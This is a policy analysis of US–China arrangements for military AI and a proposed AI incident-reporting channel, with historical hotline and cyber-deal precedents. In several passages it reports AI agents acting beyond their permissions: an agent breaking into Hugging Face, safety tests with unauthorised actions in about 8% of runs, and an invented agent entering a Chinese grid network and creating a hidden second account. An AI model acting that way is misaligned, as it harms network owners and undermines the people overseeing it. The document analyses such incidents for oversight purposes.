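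Meanwhile, American doctrine has been moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters who saw the document described it in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance says that a person currently initiates actions, but that this will change to AI initiating them while a person monitors. It says the speed of future wars "may require" fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

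The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person was always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI did not choose or strike targets by itself. That statement describes current practice, while the guidance is about what might come next. A person who monitors an AI system could still count as "involved" under Bessent's wording, so the new doctrine might not conflict with his wording.

Two other decisions suggest that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using autonomous weapons. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked for a contractual promise that the military would not use the company's AI in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court, Broadband Breakfast reports. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command,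 which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

### Chinese policy

China has said it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition covers very few. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it listed five features of a fully autonomous lethal weapon:

- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
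- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets;
- it learns by itself and expands its functions beyond what people expect.

A later Chinese paper, from 2022, used a similar list to define "unacceptable" weapons. It said acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous provided they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time. So a drone swarm with a working recall button would probably be acceptable, even if no person approved any of its targets.

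In Chinese policy, the ability to stop a weapon seems to largely satisfy Xi's phrase "under human control", so the phrase is less demanding than it may sound to an American listener. Bessent, by contrast, spoke of people being involved in the decision itself. He and Xi could both describe the Shenzhen understanding sincerely and still disagree about whether a particular weapon violated it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army had also sought to use AI to decide and act before its opponents could. He supported a clear limit on which decisions AI may make, because commanders under pressure might come to depend on its recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

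Other evidence suggests some caution in China. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found that many defence experts doubted that the technology was reliable or easy enough to understand. The Communist Party also has a political reason to limit autonomy: it insists on absolute control over the armed forces. But that concern may do more to keep major operations under the leadership's control than to protect civilians from a mistaken strike.

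China publishes much less about its internal military rules than the United States does. It has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot easily tell how its broad statements at the UN affect what a missile crew or drone operator may do.

### How both countries have acted in wider forums

The two governments have had several chances to accept common rules with other countries, mainly through UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Neither the resolutions nor the summit texts in the table are legally binding.

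| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Led | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, late 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
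| Principles, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American position changed more. Under Biden, the United States supported voluntary standards, and Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that had endorsed its declaration by April 2025. The Biden administration still opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. After Trump returned to office, the United States also began to reject some of the non-binding texts.

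China has been more consistent. It prefers to discuss these weapons at the UN, and by abstaining it avoids either voting for limits it dislikes or openly opposing them. The ban it supports would also restrict its military little, because China's definition of these weapons excludes most of those now in development.

The summit in A Coruña, Spain, is the most useful comparison with Shenzhen. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command. The United States and China did not. The principles were voluntary, so legal obligations cannot explain the refusal. The two governments may have objected to other parts of the text, or to accepting a standard written by a larger group. Whatever the reason, nine months before Bessent's interview, neither would endorse a mild written version of much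 the same idea.

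## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

By early December 2026, neither government had published a design for the incident channel. The channel should be fairly easy to build, since it needs little more than two staffed offices and a secure line. Getting the right information to those offices is harder, because that information usually starts inside a private company.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
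|---|---|---|
| A company or operator notices | Its own logs and security staff | Speed: OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in |
| It tells its government | Reporting rules, mainly for the victims of cyberattacks | A clear duty to report quickly that one's own AI agent has broken into somebody else's network |
| The government decides whether to warn | Proposals from researchers | A threshold that both governments accept |
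| An office sends the warning | An agreement to set up the channel | Named offices, staff and a standard form |
| The other side checks, replies and follows up | Diplomatic and military contacts | A deadline for replying and a list of the evidence to exchange |

### Who has to report, and how quickly

China has the shortest deadlines. Its cybersecurity incident reporting measures apply to Chinese and foreign network operators in the country and cover incidents rated "relatively large" or above, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell its sector regulator and the police, who have another half hour to inform the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public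 Security if the incident falls into the top two of four levels, according to a CAC official in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). The central government could therefore learn of a major break-in at a power company within 90 minutes of the company finding out.

The United States will still be much slower once its main federal rule takes effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but CISA did not send the final rule to the White House until 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CISA estimated that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations, a figure cited in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber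 Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's incident reporting measures | Network operators in China | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 hours for central government bodies, 4 hours for others | In force since 1 November 2025 |
| US critical infrastructure reporting act | Most larger organisations in 16 sectors | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Final rule not yet in effect |
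| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The federal rule's 72-hour reporting period starts when an organisation reasonably believes that a serious incident has happened, not when it finishes investigating. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* warns that staff can lose many of the first hours arguing over whether the event counts as a serious incident and who gets to decide. If a Chinese AI agent got into a small American waterworks, Washington might not hear about it for three days or more.

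Both the Chinese measures and the federal rule mainly require reports from victims. A useful warning to another country has to come from the source, but a company whose agent breaks into a foreign network has usually suffered no damage itself, so the federal rule would probably not apply to it. The Chinese measures define an incident partly by its harm to "the country, society, and economy", in China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. A Chinese software company whose agent damaged only an American hospital could argue that it had nothing to report.

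The state laws come closer, because they apply to the companies that make AI models. But California's law covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not the many businesses that rent those models. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or harm on a very large scale, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an agent entered a foreign power company's network but broke nothing, the incident might not qualify. New York's definitions are similar. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to.

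Specialists disagree about whether to fix this before opening the channel. The usual model is the pair of nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange arms-control notifications. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that those governments were reporting on their own weapons, whereas private companies conduct the most advanced AI research. Some of the hacking incidents in 2026 became known only because companies chose to report them. She considers a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

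In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh, who work on international strategy at the AI policy institute IAPS, accept that reporting rules are weak in both countries. They argue for starting anyway because negotiating the channel will take time while the risks grow quickly. They seem right about the timing, since even a channel that relied on voluntary reports could have carried a warning about an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But until companies have to report incidents, neither government could safely assume that the other's silence meant nothing had happened.

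### Which incidents deserve a warning

The September announcements did not define "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier American proposal of alerts for national security threats. That proposal would be hard to apply because the sender would have to guess what the other government regards as a threat to its security.

Triolo suggested to VOA the more concrete trigger of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan's example of a hospital shutdown fits a stricter test, which requires serious physical or economic harm. Sisson's test determines which warnings go to the leaders, based on whether they involve nuclear command or similarly critical systems. The table applies these tests to four invented incidents.

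| Invented incident | Triolo's test | Chan's test | Sisson's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent logs into a university website and leaves | Warn | Do not warn | Officials handle it |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Warn | Warn | Officials handle it, unless the effects spread |
| An agent enters a power company's office network and breaks nothing | Warn | Do not warn yet | Leaders may need to know |
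| An agent enters a nuclear command network and breaks nothing | Warn | Do not warn yet | Tell the leaders |

Chan's test would keep the number of warnings low, but a warning could come too late. An agent in a nuclear command network is most dangerous before it has done any damage, when the other side has found an intruder and does not know why it is there. Triolo's test would catch this case along with many trivial ones. At the rate seen in the British safety tests of August 2026, agents would take unauthorised actions in about 80 of every 1,000 runs. Most would involve nothing in China, but somebody would still have to check each one.

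Too many warnings would waste time and lead the people receiving them to stop paying attention. American companies similarly fear that the federal reporting rule would flood CISA with minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If warnings were too rare, the staff would lack practice and each one would look more alarming. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to Chinese state television, also argued for frequent reports in the post that Wallstreetcn republished, saying that without them the two countries could not build up a record of cases or learn how the risks were changing.

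As a compromise, the two offices could exchange a monthly list of minor intrusions and send an immediate warning if an AI agent entered critical infrastructure or did serious harm. Sisson's test would then determine which warnings went to the presidents. Karson and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges, to keep the channel ready for use.

They define an incident more narrowly than Triolo does, as an AI system endangering life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. That definition would exclude most quiet intrusions. But they would include the theft of a model by criminals or terrorists, even if the thieves had not used it yet.

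Some proposals would use the channel for more than reporting incidents. Triolo has also suggested a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation and stolen models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as more than the next phase of talks can deliver. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, along with a separate definition of threats serious enough to make both countries slow AI development. The thresholds for slowing development should stay separate from the reporting channel, because a government would have a strong reason not to report an accident if doing so could oblige it to slow its own companies down.

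### Who would send and answer the warnings

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but neither the Treasury nor the vice premier's office is an obvious place for a technical duty desk. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI companies. The State Department already hosts the American nuclear risk reduction centre. The department's natural counterpart would be China's foreign ministry, supported by CAC, which regulates AI models.

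Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because automated cyber defences could respond to each other faster than people can intervene (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Karson and Koh prefer a channel run by civilian agencies because military contacts tend to be disrupted first when relations worsen.

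A civilian office would be better than a military one at explaining what an AI agent had done, and most accidents will probably begin in companies. But a civilian office could not tell a commander to hold back, so if the channel is civilian, each country's office will need a tested way to reach its military command centre within minutes.

Baptista and Chen report that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, while in Washington it is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Beijing could therefore name an office fairly easily, but Washington would first have to settle which agency was in charge.

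Getting a quick answer from Beijing may be harder. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with the United States until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Existing links are not designed for speed either. Karson and Koh note that the two defence ministries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice before a call. Both governments could reduce the delay by authorising duty officers in advance to acknowledge a warning and exchange a fixed list of technical facts, leaving political questions for the leaders.

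### An invented example, hour by hour

The events in this table are invented. In them, both governments have set up the channel with the offices Karson and Koh suggest, and the law is otherwise as it was in early December 2026.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is 6 pm on Friday in Dallas and 8 am on Saturday in eastern China. A Dallas software company starts an AI agent to test a client's network and leaves it running. The agent finds a stored password, follows it to a server in China, and enters the office network of a grid operator. |
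| 5 | The operator's security team notices the login and blocks the account. It misses a second account that the agent has created. The traffic leads back to Texas. |
| 6 | The operator tells its regulator and the police, in case the incident is serious enough to require a report. |
| 6½ | The regulator rates the incident as major and informs CAC. Beijing now knows about an American intruder in the power system. |
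| 11 | An engineer in Dallas reads the agent's logs, stops it and saves a copy. |
| 14 | The company's lawyers conclude that it probably has no duty to tell anyone. The chief executive calls CAISI anyway. |
| 16 | CAISI's staff check the logs. The State Department's duty officer decides that entering a grid operator's network justifies an urgent warning. |
| 17 | The State Department sends its first message. It is 1 am on Sunday in Beijing. |
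| 17½ | The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message without commenting on it. |
| 20 | The grid operator finds the second account and closes it. Beijing asks whether the agent copied any files. |
| 41 | The State Department sends a second message listing the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. |

The warning reaches Beijing more than ten hours after the Chinese authorities learn of the intrusion, but it is still useful. From it, the operator finds out about an account that its own staff missed, and Chinese investigators get an explanation they can test and somebody to question.

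Reporting is most likely to fail at hour 14. The company hasn't caused a blackout or hurt anyone, and it rents its model instead of training one, so California's law does not apply. Neither New York's law nor the federal rule is in force yet, and the federal rule would be aimed at victims. The lawyers have good reasons to stay silent, since a report could lead to a criminal investigation, a lawsuit from the client and bad publicity. China's measures offer an operator some leniency if it has taken proper precautions and reports on time. The United States could fill the gap with a narrow rule requiring any company whose AI agent enters an outside network without permission to report it within a day, and could offer similar leniency in return.

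If the chief executive had taken the lawyers' advice, the State Department would have had nothing to send. Beijing could still have used the channel to ask about the traffic from Texas, and American officials could then have contacted the owner of the address and found the agent. Such questions may be the channel's more common use, because victims often discover an intrusion before the company responsible does. But if the intruder were really an American spy, asking would reveal that China had spotted the operation. Chinese investigators might therefore prefer to watch quietly for a few days, which would leave accidents unexplained for longer.

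### What the first message should contain

A first message for this example might read as follows:

> Between 8.10 and 19.00 Beijing time on Saturday, an AI agent run by a private US company entered your grid operator's office network without permission. It used the two accounts and the internet addresses listed below. The company has stopped the agent and kept its logs. We do not yet know whether the agent copied files or changed settings. We have seen no sign that it reached control equipment, but please check. Our technical contact is available now, and we will write again within 24 hours.

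Most of this is information the operator can use or check immediately. Washington also states what it doesn't know, which makes a later correction less suspicious. A standard form would help with translation, because addresses, times and account names are the same in both languages. Al-Sayed sees another benefit in the nuclear centres' short, formatted messages, because agreeing on a form would make the governments think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise leave open.

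China's domestic rules offer a sensible timetable that the two governments could use for reporting incidents to each other. Under those rules, an operator that cannot yet explain an incident may first report only the basic facts, such as the system affected, the time, the impact and the steps taken. It must provide the rest within 24 hours and a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident, according to China Law Library.

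The message leaves out the agent's full instructions, its model details, the client's name and how American agencies checked the story, because Beijing does not need these to protect the grid. It also leaves out any denial that the US government was involved. Jiang would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, but Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel.

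With Jiang's labels, a government can tell the other side what it most wants to know, but routine denials cause trouble. If Washington denied involvement whenever it was innocent and left the denial out when one of its own spies was responsible, the first message without a denial would amount to a confession. To avoid that, Washington would have to either lie in such cases or stop sending messages about them. It seems better to state who operated the system, if known, and leave questions about orders to the political leaders.

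### Lies, secrets and excuses

A government could use a false warning to pass off a spying operation as an accident, but to make the warning detailed, it would have to name the accounts it was using and withdraw from them. It could keep another way into the network, but the warning would prompt the victim to search for more. A government would lose almost nothing by sending a vague warning, so the other side should give it little weight.

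The risk to secrets is harder to manage. The logs give away information about the model, and the victim's questions reveal what its defences missed. The first message would have been harder to write if the agent had entered through an unknown software flaw instead of a stolen password. The grid operator would need to know about the flaw to protect itself, but Chinese intelligence might use the same flaw against American companies. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Washington could limit the damage by alerting the software's maker at once, telling Beijing only which machines to disconnect, and sharing the technical details after the flaw is repaired. That would leave the Chinese operator at a disadvantage for a while, and Beijing would probably insist on the same right to delay details when the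 victim was American.

A government might also use the channel as cover for a real attack. It could black out a city, report an accident and hope that the other side would wait for an investigation. The recipient of a warning should therefore always remain free to disconnect networks, block traffic and put its forces on alert while it checks the claim. If the attack continued after the sender claimed to have stopped it, the recipient would soon see that the sender had lied.

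Even so, a false report could make the victim hesitate for a few hours, which might matter at the start of a war. The victim would face much the same uncertainty without a channel, because the attacker could claim an accident in public or through an ambassador. The channel adds to the danger mainly if years of honest reports have made the recipient too trusting. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points to a possible advantage, which is that a departure from rivals' usual pattern of communication can serve as an early warning. If an office that normally answered within half an hour went silent during a blackout, the other side would have good reason to prepare for something worse.

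## What do earlier US–China security agreements show about what lasts?

Since 2001 Chinese officials have ignored or refused American calls in at least three crises, although the two countries have several hotlines, including one between the presidents from 1998, one between the defence ministries from 2008, and one for incidents in space (RSIS, 2023). The two governments have nevertheless kept some security arrangements going for decades. The four arrangements in the table are the closest precedents for an AI incident channel, because they deal with hacking or with accidents between armed forces.

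| Arrangement | Form | Who runs it | First serious test | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations, 1998 | Signed agreement | Defence ministries | Aircraft collision, 2001 | Delegations still meet |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Signed agreement | Defence ministries | Naval confrontation, 2009 | Exists, with a poor record in crises |
| Military memoranda, 2014 | Two signed memoranda | Defence ministries | Dangerous encounters from 2018 | Officers still review the rules |
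| Deal on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Separate statements by each government | Justice, police and security ministers | Renewed hacking and the trade war, 2018 | No known ministerial meeting since 2017 |

### The 1998 maritime agreement

US Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing in January 1998. It commits the two sides to little more than talks. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, with an admiral or general leading each delegation and the countries taking turns as host. Specialists can meet in working groups, and the two defense ministries can call a special meeting if both agree. The agreement sets no rules for encounters between ships or aircraft and does not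 create a telephone line. Either ministry can leave with three months' notice.

The agreement was first tested on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts and got no answer for hours. The agreement provided only for meetings, so it could not help them get through. The two sides held a special meeting in Guam five months later, and by April 2002 they had resumed their annual meetings, in Shanghai. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) describes the atmosphere there as professional and cooperative.

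The consultations have continued much as before, with interruptions when relations were bad. In April 2025, early in Trump's second term, American officers went to Shanghai for a working group that the US military said was about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions, as Marine Link's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025) reports. After a meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance" of China, according to CGTN (2026). The United States wants Chinese pilots to keep their distance from its planes, while China wants those planes to stop flying so close to its territory. Officers have not resolved this dispute in 28 years of meetings, but in Shanghai in November 2026 they agreed on topics for the 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*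 (2026).

### The 2008 telephone link

To use the defence hotline, one government first has to request a call or video conference between senior officials, who then speak over encrypted lines. The other side has 48 hours or more to respond, but nothing in the agreement prevents officials from talking immediately, as *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press story in Fortune, points out. A long delay is therefore a choice rather than a technical limit.

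In March 2009, a year after the two ministries set up the link, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. "No one answered. It just rang," said Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time. American and Chinese military officials spoke about 24 hours later.

David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then nothing happened. A test call can therefore show that the equipment works, but not that anyone at the other end has permission to discuss sensitive subjects.

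In the best-known refusal, on 4 February 2023, Chinese defence minister Wei Fenghe declined a request to speak to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, made hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing called it a stray civilian airship, according to Michigan Public's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). The Chinese defence ministry confirmed the refusal and said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

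Bonnie Glaser told the Associated Press that the two governments disagree about what military hotlines are for. American commanders want to talk in the first few hours of a crisis, while Chinese generals wait for their political leaders. Those leaders also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to avoid the consequences of its own provocations. That suspicion could be a serious problem in AI incidents, when Washington would typically be calling to say that something harmful had happened by accident.

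### The 2014 memoranda

In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour when their forces meet. In 2015 they added annexes on encounters between aircraft and on crisis communications, according to the Obama White House. Washington also prioritised an annex on advance notice of ballistic missile launches, but the two governments have not announced one.

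The memoranda are not legally binding, but their rules are much more specific than anything in the 1998 agreement. For example, a commander should say by radio what his ship is about to do and should avoid simulating an attack on the other side's ship.

Chinese and American forces have still had dangerous encounters. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea, according to the US Navy. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November. Beijing blames the encounters on American patrols close to its coast. The rules did not change during these years, so the rise and fall probably depended more on orders from senior leaders than on the rules.

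Officers still use the rules in the memoranda as a common standard. At meetings in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, they reviewed how well both sides had followed them. The meetings were held under the older maritime agreement, which gives officers a place to discuss the memoranda's specific rules.

### The 2015 deal on cyber theft

The agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015 is the closest precedent for the AI dialogue. It covered computer networks, combined a political promise with a regular dialogue and a hotline, and came out of a state visit. McConnell's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* explains that the two governments issued parallel statements instead of signing one text.

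The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets that would help their companies compete. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage or attacks on infrastructure. Because it barred only knowing support, a government could also comply without looking closely at what its contractors were doing.

Beijing agreed under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by walking out of an earlier cyber dialogue, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016). By September 2015 the Obama administration was also threatening sanctions.

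The American attorney general and secretary of homeland security ran the new cybercrime dialogue with Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, whom they met in Washington in December 2015. They agreed on what a request for help with a cybercrime should contain and how quickly the other side should respond. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists China's Ministry of State Security and the American intelligence community among the participants. Neither government listed an intelligence service among its participants in the 2024 Geneva talks on AI.

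The hotline took more than 14 months to set up. Officials ran a practice exercise in April 2016, then agreed on procedures in June and planned to test the line before September, The Diplomat (2016) reports. They launched it at a meeting in December. There they also said they intended to provide "timely assistance" with incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). It's unclear whether either government ever used the hotline in a serious incident.

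The dialogue at first survived the change of president. In October 2017 Trump's attorney general and acting homeland security secretary met Guo, reaffirmed the 2015 promises and said they would keep using the hotline. By then cybercrime was one of four subjects, alongside deportations, drugs and fugitives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). Both sides hoped to meet again in 2018, but there is no public record of another round. Trade relations collapsed that year. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement" and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year, according to Bloomberg.

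### Why did the hacking fall?

Joyce also said Chinese attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, Reuters reports. The deal therefore appears to have worked for about two years. The most detailed evidence comes from the American security company FireEye, which studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks.

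FireEye's monthly chart has no exact figures, and the published numbers vary. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) put the peak in different months.

| What FireEye counted | Before the deal | After the deal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active intrusions a month | More than 70 in April 2014 | Fewer than 5 in May 2016 | FCW |
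| Active intrusions a month | Just over 70 in September 2013, and 10 by early September 2015 | No figure | MIT Technology Review |
| Its investigations for clients each month | 35 on average | Between 3 and 10 | Nextgov |

FireEye appears to have counted a long intrusion in every month it remained active, since otherwise a few months at the peak would have accounted for the whole total of 262. The chart therefore shows how many networks the hackers were inside, not how many they newly entered. The counts for the last few months are probably too low, because victims often take months to discover a break-in and FireEye published its study in June 2016. FireEye also saw mainly its own customers' networks. But the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall in Chinese hacking, which its executives blamed for layoffs they announced that August.

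The main reason to doubt that the agreement caused the decline is that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye's researchers saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Specialists have offered three other explanations for the longer decline.

American pressure may explain the decline in Chinese commercial hacking, which began just after the PLA officers were charged in May 2014. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security work, credited a combination of prosecutions, sanctions and diplomacy. FireEye's technology chief told Nextgov that Chinese commercial hacking had stayed high in Europe and risen in Asia after the deal, which fits pressure from Washington better than a general change of policy in Beijing. However, FireEye's study found a decline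 since mid-2014 across the United States and 25 other countries taken together.

**Xi's reforms.** Xi was fighting corruption in the army and bringing its hackers, some of whom seem to have been working on the side, under central control. According to the 2014 indictment, for instance, a state-owned company had hired a PLA unit to build it a secret database. *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith 2016) suggests that American accusations helped Xi by showing him what his officers were doing. Most of the decline in hacking came before the army's big reorganisation on 31 December 2015, so the anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better.

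**Stealthier methods.** Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thought Chinese hackers had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, copying everything and sorting it later, to fewer, more precise thefts. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that Beijing always meant to continue and only wanted to stop getting caught. If so, FireEye's counts exaggerate the fall in theft.

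These explanations are compatible, and FireEye's researchers combined the first two. The agreement itself explains the least. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye told MIT Technology Review that Beijing could accept the deal because it had already changed direction. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons also required little change from either government. Such agreements may still be useful for recording a policy, but they are weak evidence that a promise can restrain a government that wants to act differently.

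### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed at the UN that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law. They also said states should respond when a country whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help. The White House and Beijing both welcomed the report during Xi's visit that September, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it later that year. The norm is voluntary, and no institution runs it or decides whether a state has broken it.

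Each government in effect accuses the other of violating this norm, Washington over Volt Typhoon and Beijing over its national timing centre. But in both cases the intruders allegedly gained access and did no reported damage. A government could hide in a rival's power grid for years and argue that it had complied, because the norm addresses damage and not access. An AI agent that caused a blackout by mistake would not clearly break the norm either, because the damage would be unintended.

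The part about requests for help may be more useful for AI incidents, because a government could invoke it without proving intent or accusing the other government.

### Broken contacts and their return

The longest recent break began in August 2022. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. The defence hotline apparently stayed open, since Austin could still use it to ask for a call six months later, although some news reports, such as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, say that Beijing suspended it.

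Biden and Xi announced in November 2022 that they would resume some of the dialogues China had stopped. The Chinese balloon appeared over the United States less than three months later. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that by the end of February 2023 the two defence chiefs had not spoken since meeting in Cambodia on 22 November, though the Pentagon said it had regular contact with China at other levels. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused Beijing of opening and closing channels to signal pleasure or displeasure. If he is right, China has most reason to refuse calls during a crisis, when it most wants to signal displeasure.

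At Woodside in November 2023, the presidents again agreed to restore military contacts, and this time the contacts resumed. The maritime talks restarted in April 2024 after a break of more than two years. Austin spoke to the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, the same month. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as one of many conversations aimed at improving relations.

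Contacts continued under Trump. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong agreed in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025 to set up military communication channels, UA.News reports, and officials held defence policy talks in Washington that December. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, the two sides were discussing better channels, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026).

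The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington in November, while the memorandum on accident prevention was still unfinished. Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. They discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but the Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth, Xinhua reports. If the series began with the militaries' video meeting in October 2020, they have missed some years.

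Hegseth and Admiral Paparo were also reportedly considering a visit to China, but neither government had confirmed it by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026). On paper, the military channels are in better shape than at any time since 2022, but they have not been tested by a crisis like Pelosi's Taiwan visit or the balloon since they reopened.

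### How Washington and Moscow did it

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after waiting hours for coded messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour. Leaders of both countries used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes taking off nearby were going to help the ship. An AI incident channel would have a similar purpose.

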